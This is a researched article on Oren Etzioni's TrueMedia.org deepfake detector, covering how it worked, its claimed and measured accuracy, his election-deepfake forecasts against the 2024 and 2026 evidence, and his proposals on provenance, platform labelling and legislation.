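# Oren Etzioni's advocacy on deepfakes and AI harms through TrueMedia.org

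## Oren Etzioni and the TrueMedia.org deepfake detector

Oren Etzioni is a computer scientist in Seattle and the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research laboratory. From January 2024 to January 2025, he led TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit that built a free online tool for spotting deepfakes and offered it first to journalists and later to the public. In interviews and talks during that time, he argued that AI forgeries threatened elections and that social media companies, lawmakers and users had to respond.

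By then he had taught at the University of Washington, where he is now professor emeritus, and had started and sold a series of technology companies. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, lists five, including Farecast, sold to Microsoft, and Decide, sold to eBay. He gave up his seat on the Allen Institute's board to lead TrueMedia.org.

A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video made or altered with AI so that it appears to show something that did not happen. A cheap fake misleads without AI, using real footage that someone has cut, slowed or mislabelled. TrueMedia.org practised post-hoc detection, judging from the media file itself, after publication, whether AI had made or altered it. Other approaches mark the file in advance. A provenance record, attached to the file, shows where it came from and how it changed. A watermark is a visible or hidden mark that lets people or software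 recognise AI-generated media.

### The San Francisco meeting and the founding

Etzioni traced the project to a small meeting with President Biden in San Francisco in the summer of 2023. His fullest account is in a podcast interview that the Center for Humane Technology (2024) published on 10 October 2024. He went to the meeting as one of the optimists, and several guests talked about "moonshot" projects. But he remembered a warning from Tristan Harris, the center's co-founder and the podcast's host. Harris had described how a deepfake could suddenly shock a society, for instance by sending markets down with a picture of the Pentagon being bombed. Etzioni applied the idea to politics and began to worry about a forgery released a day or two before a close vote.

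The meeting took place on 20 June 2023, although Harris dates it to July in the interview and Etzioni does not correct the date. The White House's *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers in San Franscisco, California* (2023), issued on 21 June, dates the meeting to the previous day, and the White House press pool (2023) named both Harris and Etzioni among those present.

Etzioni then looked for detection tools and found "a desert", he told the audience at *IA Summit 2024*, a conference run by the venture capital firm Madrona. Intelligence agencies and large corporations had tools that election officials and the public lacked. Garrett Camp, a co-founder of Uber, agreed to pay for a detection tool through his foundation, Camp.org. When TrueMedia.org was announced in January 2024, GeekWire described it as a multimillion-dollar project. Aerin Kim, who was the project's first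 machine-learning engineer and later led its machine-learning team, recalls in *From Deepfake Detection to AI Video Generation* that work began in December 2023 and produced a first version in three months. The engineering team had about 15 people, including volunteers and interns.

### How the detector worked

Users submitted media to TrueMedia.org by pasting in the address of a social media post, uploading an image, audio or video file, or tagging its bot in a reply on X. If the user gave a link, the system first had to extract the media from the post. This was difficult because each platform embeds media differently and many try to block automated downloads. TrueMedia.org wrote a separate program for this, with a specialised extractor for each platform.

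The system then sent the file to several companies' detectors at the same time, including Hive, Reality Defender, Sensity and, for audio, Pindrop. TrueMedia.org said in its *FAQ* that most of its detectors came from partners like these.

Meanwhile TrueMedia.org's own models analysed the same file. Kim's team had tried every detector it could find on the code-sharing site GitHub, picked the promising ones and trained them further. One of these, GenConViT, took sample frames from a video and checked each for visual artefacts. Two more, FTCN and StyleFlow, compared successive frames, since a fake can look right in every still but move unnaturally. Another detector used only the soundtrack. Speech-recognition software turned it into text, and a language model scored the text on phrasing, coherence and agreement with known facts. The system also ran a reverse search, which looks for earlier copies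 of an image on the web and can find the original of a doctored picture.

The system combined the models' results in a vote that accounted for each model's confidence, and usually showed the user a graded verdict within about a minute. Red meant fairly high confidence that the item was fake, and yellow meant the result was uncertain. Users could read each detector's result below the verdict. If someone had already submitted the same item, the system returned the stored answer immediately. By October 2024, human analysts were also checking verdicts after the system issued them.

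In Marketplace's *Deepfake detectors promise to tell truth from AI-generated fiction. Do they work?* (2024), the presenter gave TrueMedia.org's detector a fake video in which Florida Governor Ron DeSantis appeared to drop out of the Republican presidential primary. Ten models analyzed the video, five for the voice and five for the face. The tool ringed the video in red, marked it "highly suspicious" and reported substantial evidence of manipulation. Etzioni described the voice evidence only in general terms because he did not want to teach forgers how to avoid detection.

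He spoke more openly about an example from other people's research. Lip-sync software adds new audio to a real video and alters the speaker's mouth to match. The altered mouth can fool a viewer even if its movements don't quite match the words. In *Lost in Translation*, Bohacek and Farid (2024) used this mismatch to detect deepfakes. They transcribed the audio with speech-to-text software and the mouth movements with lip-reading software, then compared the two transcripts. The transcripts differed much more in lip-sync deepfakes than in authentic videos.

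*DiMoDif* (2024) gives one way to measure the disagreement between the audio and lip-reading transcripts: count the edits needed to turn one into the other, and divide by their combined length. Identical transcripts score 0% and completely different ones 100%. Suppose the audio transcript is "I am leaving the race today" and the lip-reading transcript is "I am winning the race today". Counting in words for simplicity, that is one deletion and one insertion across twelve words, or about 17%. Lip-reading software makes mistakes on genuine footage too, so a detector has to look for scores well above what real videos normally produce.

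It is unclear whether TrueMedia.org ever ran this test itself. Kim describes no in-house model that reads lips and mentions only early experiments in combining visual signals with audio transcripts.

### Launch, closure and what came after

TrueMedia.org opened the tool to journalists and fact-checkers on 2 April 2024. GeekWire reported that the organisation was limiting access partly to keep adversaries from studying its methods. On 18 September, seven weeks before the US election, it opened the tool to everyone, announcing the change in a release titled *TrueMedia.org Makes Deepfake Detection Tool Freely Available to Public* (2024).

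On 7 January 2025 TrueMedia.org announced in *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025) that users had until 13 January to download their data, and said it had analysed more than 60,000 items. Etzioni told GeekWire that the service was expensive to run. The group had considered raising more money or becoming a company, but becoming a company did not fit its charter, and he had always meant it to be a project for 2024. He judged that releasing the technology would do the most good. He also said he was returning to start-ups, and he soon helped launch one called Vercept.

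*Open source release* (2025), posted on 27 January, made the detection models, web application and X bot available under a licence that permits commercial use. However, according to a 3 February note in the code repository, *ML Models Collection*, TrueMedia.org had not yet shared the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) because it was still working out how to prevent misuse. Outsiders therefore had the code but would have had to train the detectors themselves.

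Georgetown University took over the project later in 2025, according to the McCourt School of Public Policy's announcement, *TrueMedia finds new home at Georgetown's McCourt School*. GeekWire reported that Etzioni would be an informal adviser. TrueMedia's *How It Works* describes the relaunched service as a closed beta that checks images and audio, with human verification. It does not list video among the media checked. The service also has a new function that judges whether written claims are true, which Etzioni had kept out of the original.

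### Accuracy, claimed and measured

The accuracy Etzioni claimed for the detector rose slightly over the year. At the April launch he put it at about 90%. In June he told Marketplace that the tool's accuracy was "well above 90%" on deepfakes that users and journalists had come across on social media, and in October he told Harris it was "comfortably above 90%". *Start Something with Oren Etzioni* (Price, 2024) quotes him as saying that 90% "still means we make plenty of errors".

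The figure covered only images, audio and video. TrueMedia.org did not try to detect AI-written text or assess whether claims were true, although the language model that scored transcripts did use factual agreement as a clue. Cheap fakes, such as real photographs with false captions, were also outside its scope. The tool could correctly identify such a photograph as real and still leave the user misled.

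Kim's account is more detailed and less flattering. On user-uploaded videos that the models had not seen before, she reports accuracy above 90%, precision (the share of flagged items that are fake) of about 92%, and recall (the share of fakes the system catches) of around 75%. About one fake video in four therefore got through. Accuracy can still exceed 90% if most of the videos are genuine. For every 100 fakes, such a system misses 25 and wrongly flags six or seven genuine videos, so its error rate stays below 10% only if there are at least 215 or so genuine videos for every 100 fakes. Recall would matter more than overall accuracy to someone checking a clip that already looks suspicious.

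Two months after the service closed, its former staff published *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a much tougher test of the underlying technology. Etzioni was a co-author. The dataset contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had submitted to TrueMedia.org or flagged on X as possibly manipulated during 2024. The material came from 88 websites and covers 52 languages. Seven people labelled it by tracing items to their original sources, consulting professional fact-checkers and looking for signs such as mouths out of sync with the sound. They discarded any items they could not settle.

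The team then ran nine open-source detectors, three for each type of media, and compared the results with the detectors' scores on the datasets their developers had originally used. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The researchers also tested 22 commercial models from seven companies that had partnered with TrueMedia.org, but did not reveal which company got which score.

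| Medium | Open-source AUC, older datasets | Open-source AUC, Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Accuracy of best commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 78% |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 89% |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 82% |

Chandra and colleagues put the average fall in AUC at 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, though the video scores they list give a fall nearer 41%. By any of these figures, detectors that had looked almost perfect in the laboratory did little better than guessing. Further training on part of the new collection helped considerably with audio and video, and the best open-source video model reached 75% accuracy, close to the best commercial one. The researchers suspect that the companies' advantage comes mostly from their training data.

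No commercial model reached 90% accuracy, which the paper treats as a lower bound for human forensic analysts. That comparison is less firm than it looks, because nobody tested analysts on the benchmark. The 90% figure was inferred from a check in which the team lead reviewed a tenth of the labels and disagreed with 6.6% to 9% of them. The labellers could also search the web for the original, while a detector had only the file. The audio scores probably overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the labellers relied partly on commercial detectors' verdicts when they called some clips fake.

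The paper also doesn't directly refute Etzioni's 90% figure, because it scores models one at a time and gives no result for TrueMedia.org's combined vote, which he said was substantially more accurate than any single detector. The second-best commercial video model scored only 66%, so the vote had to improve a lot on individual models like that one to reach 90%.

In April 2024 Etzioni called the contest with forgers an arms race and said that "thus far, at least, detection has been able to keep up". A 2025 guide for reporters in the Columbia Journalism Review concluded that it largely had not, and results from 2026 are worse. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) generated 2,420 clips of people speaking in public with seven recent video models and mixed them with 271 real ones. Human viewers identified 52.6% of the fakes. The best of nine academic detectors had an AUC of about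 0.70, and one that had scored 0.94 on an earlier face-swap collection dropped to 0.50. All nine were trained on a dataset published in 2019, which explains some of that failure.

*Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to videos as they spread through social media, where TrueMedia.org's users found theirs. Platforms compress a video again each time someone reposts it, and compression removes the faint traces that many detectors depend on. The AUC of one of the strongest detectors fell from 0.93 to near 0.5 within five rounds of compression. When 18 detectors were each set to wrongly flag only 1% of real videos, the best caught 14% of the fakes.

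Both of these 2026 studies used detectors whose code is public, so they don't show how the paid services TrueMedia.org relied on would perform today. The limited evidence on commercial products suggests a similar but less stark shortfall outside the laboratory. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites audits in which commercial tools fell short on real political deepfakes, and *VendorBench-100* (2026) calls the wider record on real-world data "consistently discouraging". Liu and colleagues suggest that detection from the file alone "may have reached its limits", and recommend watermarking alongside better-trained detectors.

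## The warning that deepfakes could swing an election, and what happened

Etzioni warned that AI had made forgery cheap, that people could not reliably tell forgeries from real media, and that forgeries would spread quickly on social networks. If one appeared a day or two before a close vote, he argued, the correction would come too late. In its launch statement, *Announcing TrueMedia.org* (2024), his organisation cited a sharp fall in the cost of forgery and called disinformation spread over social networks "the Achilles heel of democracy".

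Much of the argument depends on timing. Journalists have time to debunk a fake that appears a month before the vote, but even a clumsy one released in the last hours might keep some people at home, which could change the result of a close race.

Two real cases resembled this scenario. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party came second, though that alone doesn't show that the recording lost it votes. Then in January 2024 a robocall imitating President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire to skip the primary and save their vote for November. In this case the fact-checking site PolitiFact published a correction on 22 January, the day before the primary, which was in time for anyone who saw it.

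### What he forecast, and when

Etzioni was among the first researchers to warn, in 2019, that new AI would speed up disinformation, according to *An A.I. Researcher Takes On Election Deepfakes*, an April 2024 profile in The New York Times. By mid-2023, he feared that deepfakes would swing a major election.

Etzioni made his most quoted forecast just before TrueMedia.org's launch. "I expect a tsunami of misinformation," he told the Associated Press in a story that Fortune (2023) carried on 28 December. He said he could not prove it and hoped to be wrong, but was "completely terrified". He imagined fakes of Biden being rushed to hospital, or of a run on the banks. About a week later, a group of technologists who had worked on political campaigns wrote in The Information that they were "not so sure" about his forecast and a similar one from Eric Schmidt, the former Google chairman.

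Once he was running TrueMedia.org, Etzioni made a narrower prediction. In ZDNET's *More political deepfakes exist than you think, according to this AI expert*, published on 3 June 2024, he offered to bet $1,000 at even odds that "an unprecedented set" of deepfakes would appear by November. He conceded that there wasn't "an enormous amount" in circulation yet, but suspected that much of what existed was on services such as Telegram, where the public never saw it. He said his team was already seeing "trial runs", and called attempts to disrupt elections, whether nationally or at a single polling station, "a matter of when, not if".

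These statements mix three claims, each with different evidence: that there would be many fakes, that voters would believe them, and that a fake could change an election result. The bet was only about how many deepfakes would appear, and "when, not if" was about attempts, successful or not.

### How many fakes appeared

By most counts, there was no tsunami of deepfakes in the 2024 elections. WIRED's AI Elections Project recorded 78 uses of AI in elections around the world. A German Marshall Fund list that began in September 2023 had 133 entries.

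Such lists are certainly incomplete. *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections*, from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, describes how researchers looked through political ads on Meta and Google by hand for a small grey line reading "digitally created", because the companies had left the AI labels out of the searchable data. The researchers found 71 examples.

Comparisons with other kinds of misinformation also suggest that deepfakes played a small part. The News Literacy Project, which documented false claims about the US election, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan cite that figure in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, their analysis of the WIRED cases for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also report that cheap fakes outnumbered deepfakes by more than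 20 to one in Bangladesh. These ratios depend on fact-checkers recognising which items involved AI, and the detectors of the time were unreliable, but fact-checkers would have had to miss a great many deepfakes to close a gap that wide.

Etzioni would probably have won his bet anyway, because "unprecedented" only meant more deepfakes than in earlier elections, when tools for making convincing ones were much harder to get.

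The surge came two years later, in American campaign advertising. The American Prospect (2026) reports that in 2024 campaigns worried about a public backlash if they used AI. By the 2026 midterms, many no longer worried. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) lists deepfakes from both parties, including an ad that showed Kentucky congressman Thomas Massie holding hands with two Democratic congresswomen.

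The best figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. Its researchers followed news reports of AI ads, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, and watched for AI imagery in their own monitoring of television and online ads. They then added up the tracking firm AdImpact's estimates of spending on each ad. In May they had found 33 ads and about $20 million in spending. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) put the totals at 164 ads and just under $80 million by 4 September. On 6 October, the project's directors still gave a figure of $80 million, for "almost 170" ads, in Ridout, Fowler and Franz (2026), *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*.

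Etzioni returned to his forecast in *Etzioni on AI* (2026), a column GeekWire published on 25 October. He argued that the AI political ads he had predicted had arrived, and that they came from American campaigns rather than foreign operatives. He put spending on them at $137 million, a figure from the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), released ten days earlier. It covers 220 ads through 11 October and updates the earlier $80 million figure. The project had found less than $50,000 in such spending for the whole 2024 campaign.

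The $137 million covers more than deepfakes. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) explains that the count includes ads that used AI for something as ordinary as a stock shot of a handshake. But the researchers also miss many ads. Michael Franz, one of the directors of the Wesleyan Media Project, said in its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that they catch obvious deepfakes but overlook subtler uses of AI. The full $137 million is still modest for American politics, where advertisers spent more than three times as much on Senate races alone in the two weeks to 11 October.

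Republican candidates and groups paid for 81% of the ads and Democrats for 12%, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). Only 27% of the ads carried a disclaimer about AI, and the true share is probably lower because the researchers found some of the ads by searching for disclaimers. In the September count, ads without a disclaimer accounted for 78% of the spending.

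Etzioni was right that political deepfakes would become common, but he predicted the "tsunami" too early, and it took a different form from the one TrueMedia.org had prepared for. Its launch statement described disinformation going viral on social networks, whereas many of the 2026 ads ran on paid airtime long before polling day, which gave their targets a chance to respond.

### Whether voters were fooled

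Kapoor and Narayanan sorted the 78 cases by apparent intent. They called a case deceptive if, for instance, someone had used AI to show a candidate saying something the candidate never said. They counted parody, unintentional chatbot errors and openly disclosed campaign uses as non-deceptive. A California candidate with laryngitis, for example, used a clone of his own voice to read typed messages to voters. By this test, 39 of the 78 cases were not deceptive. Four of the other 39 were financial scams, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception in a year of elections worldwide.

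However, intent does not reliably predict effect, since viewers may take a satirical image as real or disbelieve a deliberate lie. The study therefore shows how often, among known cases, people tried to deceive voters with AI, but not how many voters were deceived.

Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated that each deceptive item would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI, using a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor. Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, PolitiFact's review of the year, reports that a New Orleans magician made the audio for the Biden robocall in 20 minutes for $1. A human impersonator would have charged more, but hardly enough to deter the political consultant who commissioned the call.

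This is a serious objection to the first step in Etzioni's argument, since a fall in the price of making fakes matters little if the old price deterred nobody. It is strongest for a single recording like the robocall. Someone who wanted hundreds of different fakes, or who had no idea how to hire an impersonator, would gain much more from AI. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the hard part has always been getting people to see misinformation, and that AI doesn't make that cheaper.

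Much of the AI material that spread in 2024 wasn't meant to pass as real. Researchers at Purdue University who kept a database of political deepfakes found that satire was the most common purpose. Danielle Lee Tomson, who studied election rumours at the University of Washington, told GeekWire that such images worked by influencing viewers' mood. A picture of Donald Trump playing linebacker for the Steelers may make viewers feel something about him even though nobody thinks it's real.

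Some of the 2026 ads are harder to classify. In the Texas Senate race, the Republican Ken Paxton ran a realistic ad in which an AI version of his opponent, James Talarico, gave a speech about God and gender. Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) adds that the ad drew on things Talarico had really said, but changed some of the wording and left out some of the context. An earlier Republican ad showed an AI Talarico reading his real social media posts aloud. Someone who watched it could learn what Talarico actually wrote but later falsely remember hearing him say it.

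The title of Etzioni's column also states that "most voters can't spot the fakes". Two findings partly support this. More than half of Americans told the Pew Research Center in September 2025 that they weren't confident they could detect AI content (Capital News Service, 2026), and viewers in the *DF26* experiment caught only about half of the fakes. But the survey measured confidence rather than ability, and the people in the experiment weren't judging campaign ads. Many of those ads are easy to recognize as fake. One in Georgia showed a candidate inflating a hot air balloon with his own breath. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, describes some of the attack ads as much more obviously fake than others.

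Even voters who recognize a deepfake may be influenced by it. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that people who watch a public figure do something bad can keep the negative feeling even when they know the footage is synthetic. Travis Ridout, another of the Wesleyan directors, made a similar point to Rogelberg. If they are right, Etzioni's argument overlooks a harm that a detector can't prevent, because a red verdict only labels the video as fake, which these viewers already know.

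Campaigns that use deepfakes also take a risk. In an October 2026 poll by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said.

### Whether a fake changed a result

The scenario Etzioni feared most didn't happen in the 2024 US presidential election. Hany Farid, the Berkeley specialist in manipulated media, described the same "nightmare situation" to NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2024), in which a bombshell image, video or recording is released around election day. Daniel Schiff, one of the Purdue researchers, told Tuquero that there had been no "massive eleventh hour campaign" to mislead people about where to vote. He thought such misinformation was unlikely to have decided the presidential race, but he didn't say the same of every local contest,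 where a much smaller effect could matter.

Foreign governments mostly used older methods. US intelligence officials said in September 2024 that AI had not "revolutionized" foreign influence operations. In one widely shared video, which analysts tied to a Russian network, a paid actor falsely accused Kamala Harris of injuring her in a hit-and-run.

Kapoor and Narayanan think better technology will do little to change this. They argue that people accept misinformation mainly when it fits what they already believe, so more of it reaches the same partisans and persuades few others. They add that this argument applies best to polarised countries with close races, where both parties can already reach voters easily.

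That is a good argument about persuasion, but Etzioni's scenario doesn't require anyone to switch sides. The New Hampshire robocall used the voice of a Democratic president to tell people to stay home. Such a fake relies on supporters' trust in their own side and only has to lower turnout. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that it had much effect, since people had to believe that the president was phoning them personally. A more plausible caller, such as a local election official announcing a changed polling place, might have more effect.

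The warnings may also have helped. Before the 2024 vote, sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections, Meta made advertisers disclose AI in political ads, and OpenAI blocked images of real people. Schiff believes these measures, deepfake detection, and efforts to raise public awareness all mattered. If so, forecasts like Etzioni's may have helped prevent the outcome he warned of. But there is no way to test how the election would have gone without the safeguards, and they clearly had gaps. PolitiFact, for example, got Meta's image generator to produce pictures supporting the false story that Haitian immigrants were eating pets in Ohio.

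One quiet election also can't rule out a small risk. If a decisive last-minute fake had, say, a one in twenty chance of appearing in any election, most elections would pass without one. The 2024 evidence counts heavily against a "tsunami" of fakes, but much less against the claim that one could someday tip a close race.

The Wesleyan figures for 2026 measure ads and money, so they can't show whether the ads changed votes. To find out whether the Paxton ad did, researchers would need to compare people who saw it with similar people who didn't. They would also need to separate the effect of the AI from that of the attack, since a conventional ad quoting the same remarks might have worked just as well. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that Paxton might have done better simply to quote the remarks.

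### Real footage dismissed as fake

Nathaniel Persily, co-director of the Stanford Law AI Initiative, thinks warnings like Etzioni's emphasize the wrong danger. He told Axios in September 2026 that the main harm from AI media is not that people will be duped. He worries more that someone caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as a deepfake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are sceptical about much else in the deepfake debate, list it among the real dangers.

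Candidates were already dismissing real evidence as AI-generated in the 2024 campaign. Trump claimed that a real video montage of his gaffes was AI-generated, and later said the same about a real photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI when CNN reported offensive comments he had made on a pornographic forum. An expert called his explanation "nearly impossible", and he lost the election.

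These denials required only an audience that knew convincing deepfakes were possible, so warnings about deepfakes can make the problem worse. Ridout said voters are tempted to think, "I'm not going to believe anything". Kreps pointed out that constant vigilance is tiring, and that some people will come to treat everything as fake until someone proves otherwise.

A detector could help here, because TrueMedia.org's tool could also give a green verdict of "authentic". That might have helped against Trump's claim about the crowd, but it wouldn't have helped against Robinson's, because the disputed posts were text, which the tool didn't check. A detector can also do harm if it wrongly flags a genuine recording, because the person in it can then use the result as an excuse to dismiss it.

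## His proposed remedies: provenance, platform labels and law

In an October 2024 interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Etzioni described detection as one part of an "ecosystem" that also needed marks in media files, warnings from social media companies, new laws and a more sceptical public.

### Provenance and watermarking

In 2019, while running the Allen Institute, Etzioni wrote an article for Harvard Business Review called "How Will We Prevent AI-Based Forgery?" At the time, he favoured digital signatures. His father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, summarised the idea in "It's Time to Deep-Six Deepfakes", an article in The National Interest written just after Facebook banned deepfake videos in January 2020. Oren Etzioni proposed that emails, image uploads and in effect everything else people did online carry a signature by default, certified by central authorities, encryption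 or blockchain. He accepted that people would still need some way to speak anonymously.

To sign a file, the sender's software computes a short code from the file and a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the sender signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. A forger who makes a fake video of the president can't sign it as the White House without the White House's secret key.

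The main industry standard for provenance, C2PA, uses such signatures. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, a camera, editing program or image generator attaches signed statements about a file's origin, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. Leica released the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023.

A year later, Etzioni told Harris that provenance and watermarking were "very important technology" but "completely impractical" for the time being. He said watermarks are fairly easy to remove. Even if every AI-generated image had one, he argued, they would help only if the viewer's browser or social media app checked for them and displayed the result, because most people won't check for themselves.

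He had lost confidence that such marks could work soon, but later in the same interview he named watermarking, alongside post-hoc detection, as one way to enforce future laws. He also treated watermarks and the signatures he had proposed in 2019 as the same idea. A watermark identifies a fake, so a forger gains by removing it, whereas the signatures identify genuine items, and a forger gains nothing by stripping one from a real photograph. His first reason is therefore a good argument against watermarks but a weak one against his earlier proposal.

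Another problem with that proposal is that people can remove provenance data. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that removing it remains useful unless people treat its absence as suspicious, which requires nearly all media, real or synthetic, to carry it. Signing media "by default", as Etzioni proposed, would have met that condition. Today most genuine photographs have no signature, so a missing one proves very little. If signing did become universal, an anonymous witness with an unsigned video would have trouble being believed.

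*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an independent security analysis of C2PA, concludes that the specifications fail to achieve their stated security goals, a further weakness that Etzioni didn't mention. It advises against relying on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence. If this is right, an app could display provenance data accurately and still mislead its users.

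Several audits have since tested Etzioni's second reason by uploading AI-generated files and recording what the platforms showed. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) used one video from OpenAI's Sora app. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test the same month and followed up in March 2026 with *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues tested 17 files from ten AI tools in *Drowning in AI Slop*.

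| Audit | What the testers uploaded | What the platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, October 2025 | One video to eight platforms | One of eight |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts across five platforms | 169 posts (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos across five platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads across four platforms | 36 uploads (61%) |

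The 2025 results supported him almost completely. All eight platforms in the Washington Post test stripped the provenance data from the video. Only YouTube gave any notice, and viewers had to click on the description to find it. Andy Parsons, who works on C2PA at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally, which is close to the failure Etzioni had described a year earlier.

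Labelling improved in 2026. In March, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI images that Instagram recognised. By September Instagram was labelling 14 of 17 files, a big change from March, although the sample was small and included more AI tools.

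Even so, Rijsbosch and colleagues found detectable AI signals in 15 of their 17 files, so platforms were missing marks that free tools could read. The platforms also removed most of the metadata after upload, so a clip that someone downloads and reposts elsewhere usually loses its record. The invisible watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools look for tended to survive. They lasted better than Etzioni's first reason would suggest, but nobody in the experiment was trying to remove them.

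The platforms labelled deepfakes from ordinary users less often than the test uploads. The researchers searched the four platforms for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and examined 400 of the posts they found. They judged 43 to be deepfakes, and only 14 of those had a platform label. Some of the people who posted the other 29 may have removed the marks from the file or used tools that never added any, and a platform that relies on those marks will miss such posts.

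### Labels on social media

Harris asked Etzioni whether companies such as Facebook and Twitter should build a detector like TrueMedia.org's into their products and run it on everything users post. "Absolutely," he replied. He had talked to the major social networks and didn't think they were "rushing to do this".

Harris suggested that the expense of checking every upload was holding the platforms back. Etzioni thought this cost was very small for companies of that size. He said the main incentive was "revenue not cost", because the worst fakes attract clicks and the platforms' algorithms spread them. He also called the situation a kind of tragedy of the commons, in which no company thinks it's responsible for telling the public that AI has manipulated something.

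He gave no figures for this, but later research makes it more plausible. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies which found that engagement can fall when a post carries an AI label, so a platform that labels more fakes may lose some of the activity it sells to advertisers.

Still, lost revenue doesn't explain everything in the audits. Indicator found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label images from their own AI tools, and it's hard to see how they profited from that. Hany Farid, a forensics specialist at Berkeley, told the publication that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". Neglect would produce the same results, and it would also support Etzioni's conclusion that companies without an economic incentive to act need a legal one.

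Harris then raised a harder problem. If platforms have to use a detector that is wrong 10% of the time, they will face justified complaints that they are dismissing real content as fake.

When fakes are rare, most of a detector's warnings can be wrong even if its error rate is only 10%. Suppose that 1% of a million posts are fake, and that the detector is right 90% of the time on both fake and real posts. It would flag 9,000 of the 10,000 fakes, but also 99,000 of the 990,000 real posts. Only 9,000 of its 108,000 warnings, or about 8%, would be correct.

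The share of flags that are correct depends on how common fakes are. In the sample that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected using words like "war", about 11% of posts were deepfakes. At that rate, the same detector's flags would be right about half the time. Platforms would therefore do better to check posts on subjects where fakes are common, or posts that users have already questioned. TrueMedia.org did the latter, since people mostly brought it items they doubted.

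Making the detector more cautious would help less than one might hope. The best detector in Liu and colleagues' strict test caught 14% of fakes while wrongly flagging 1% of real videos. In the million-post example, it would produce 1,400 correct flags and 9,900 wrong ones, so about one warning in eight would be right.

Etzioni accepted that accuracy was "a very fair concern" and that any detector would always make mistakes. He therefore suggested that platforms label posts rather than take any down. The label would say that a post "may be suspicious" according to TrueMedia.org or some other body, so that people would take an extra minute before forwarding it. He argued that having information is always a good thing.

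The arithmetic partly supports him. In the example, a flag raises the chance that a post is fake from 1% to 8%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.1%, so the label does give users some information. But a flagged post would still probably be real, and few people would understand "may be suspicious" to mean that. A label that stated the odds would be less misleading, but users might well ignore it.

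Meta's "Made with AI" label, introduced in May 2024, appeared on genuine photographs that people had retouched with tools such as Adobe's Generative Fill (Rijo, 2026, *AI disclosure label*). Photographers complained, and on 1 July Meta changed the label to "AI info", which is less accusatory but also less informative.

Etzioni's claim that information is always good is too strong, because labels can mislead people. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labels helped people recognise AI content and resist misinformation, but also research showing that labels can make people doubt true claims presented with AI imagery and trust misleading AI content that carries no label. The second effect is a particular worry with an imperfect detector, since the 1,000 fakes it missed in the example would look as though they had passed a check.

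As a compromise, YouTube lets creators remove labels applied by its own detection system, introduced in May 2026, but not labels based on more reliable signals. This gives creators a remedy for false flags, although someone posting a deliberate fake can presumably use it too.

### Laws

Etzioni wanted legislation to start with the gravest cases. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, he named elections, non-consensual pornography and child sexual abuse material, though he thought the last was already better controlled. He said the rules would have to respect free speech and limit the burden on companies. California had just passed laws on election deepfakes, and he hoped that other states would copy them and that this would lead to federal or even international rules.

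By June 2026, more than 30 states had some rule on AI in political advertising, most commonly a disclaimer requirement, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set number of days before an election, and Maryland bans them all year, according to Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026).

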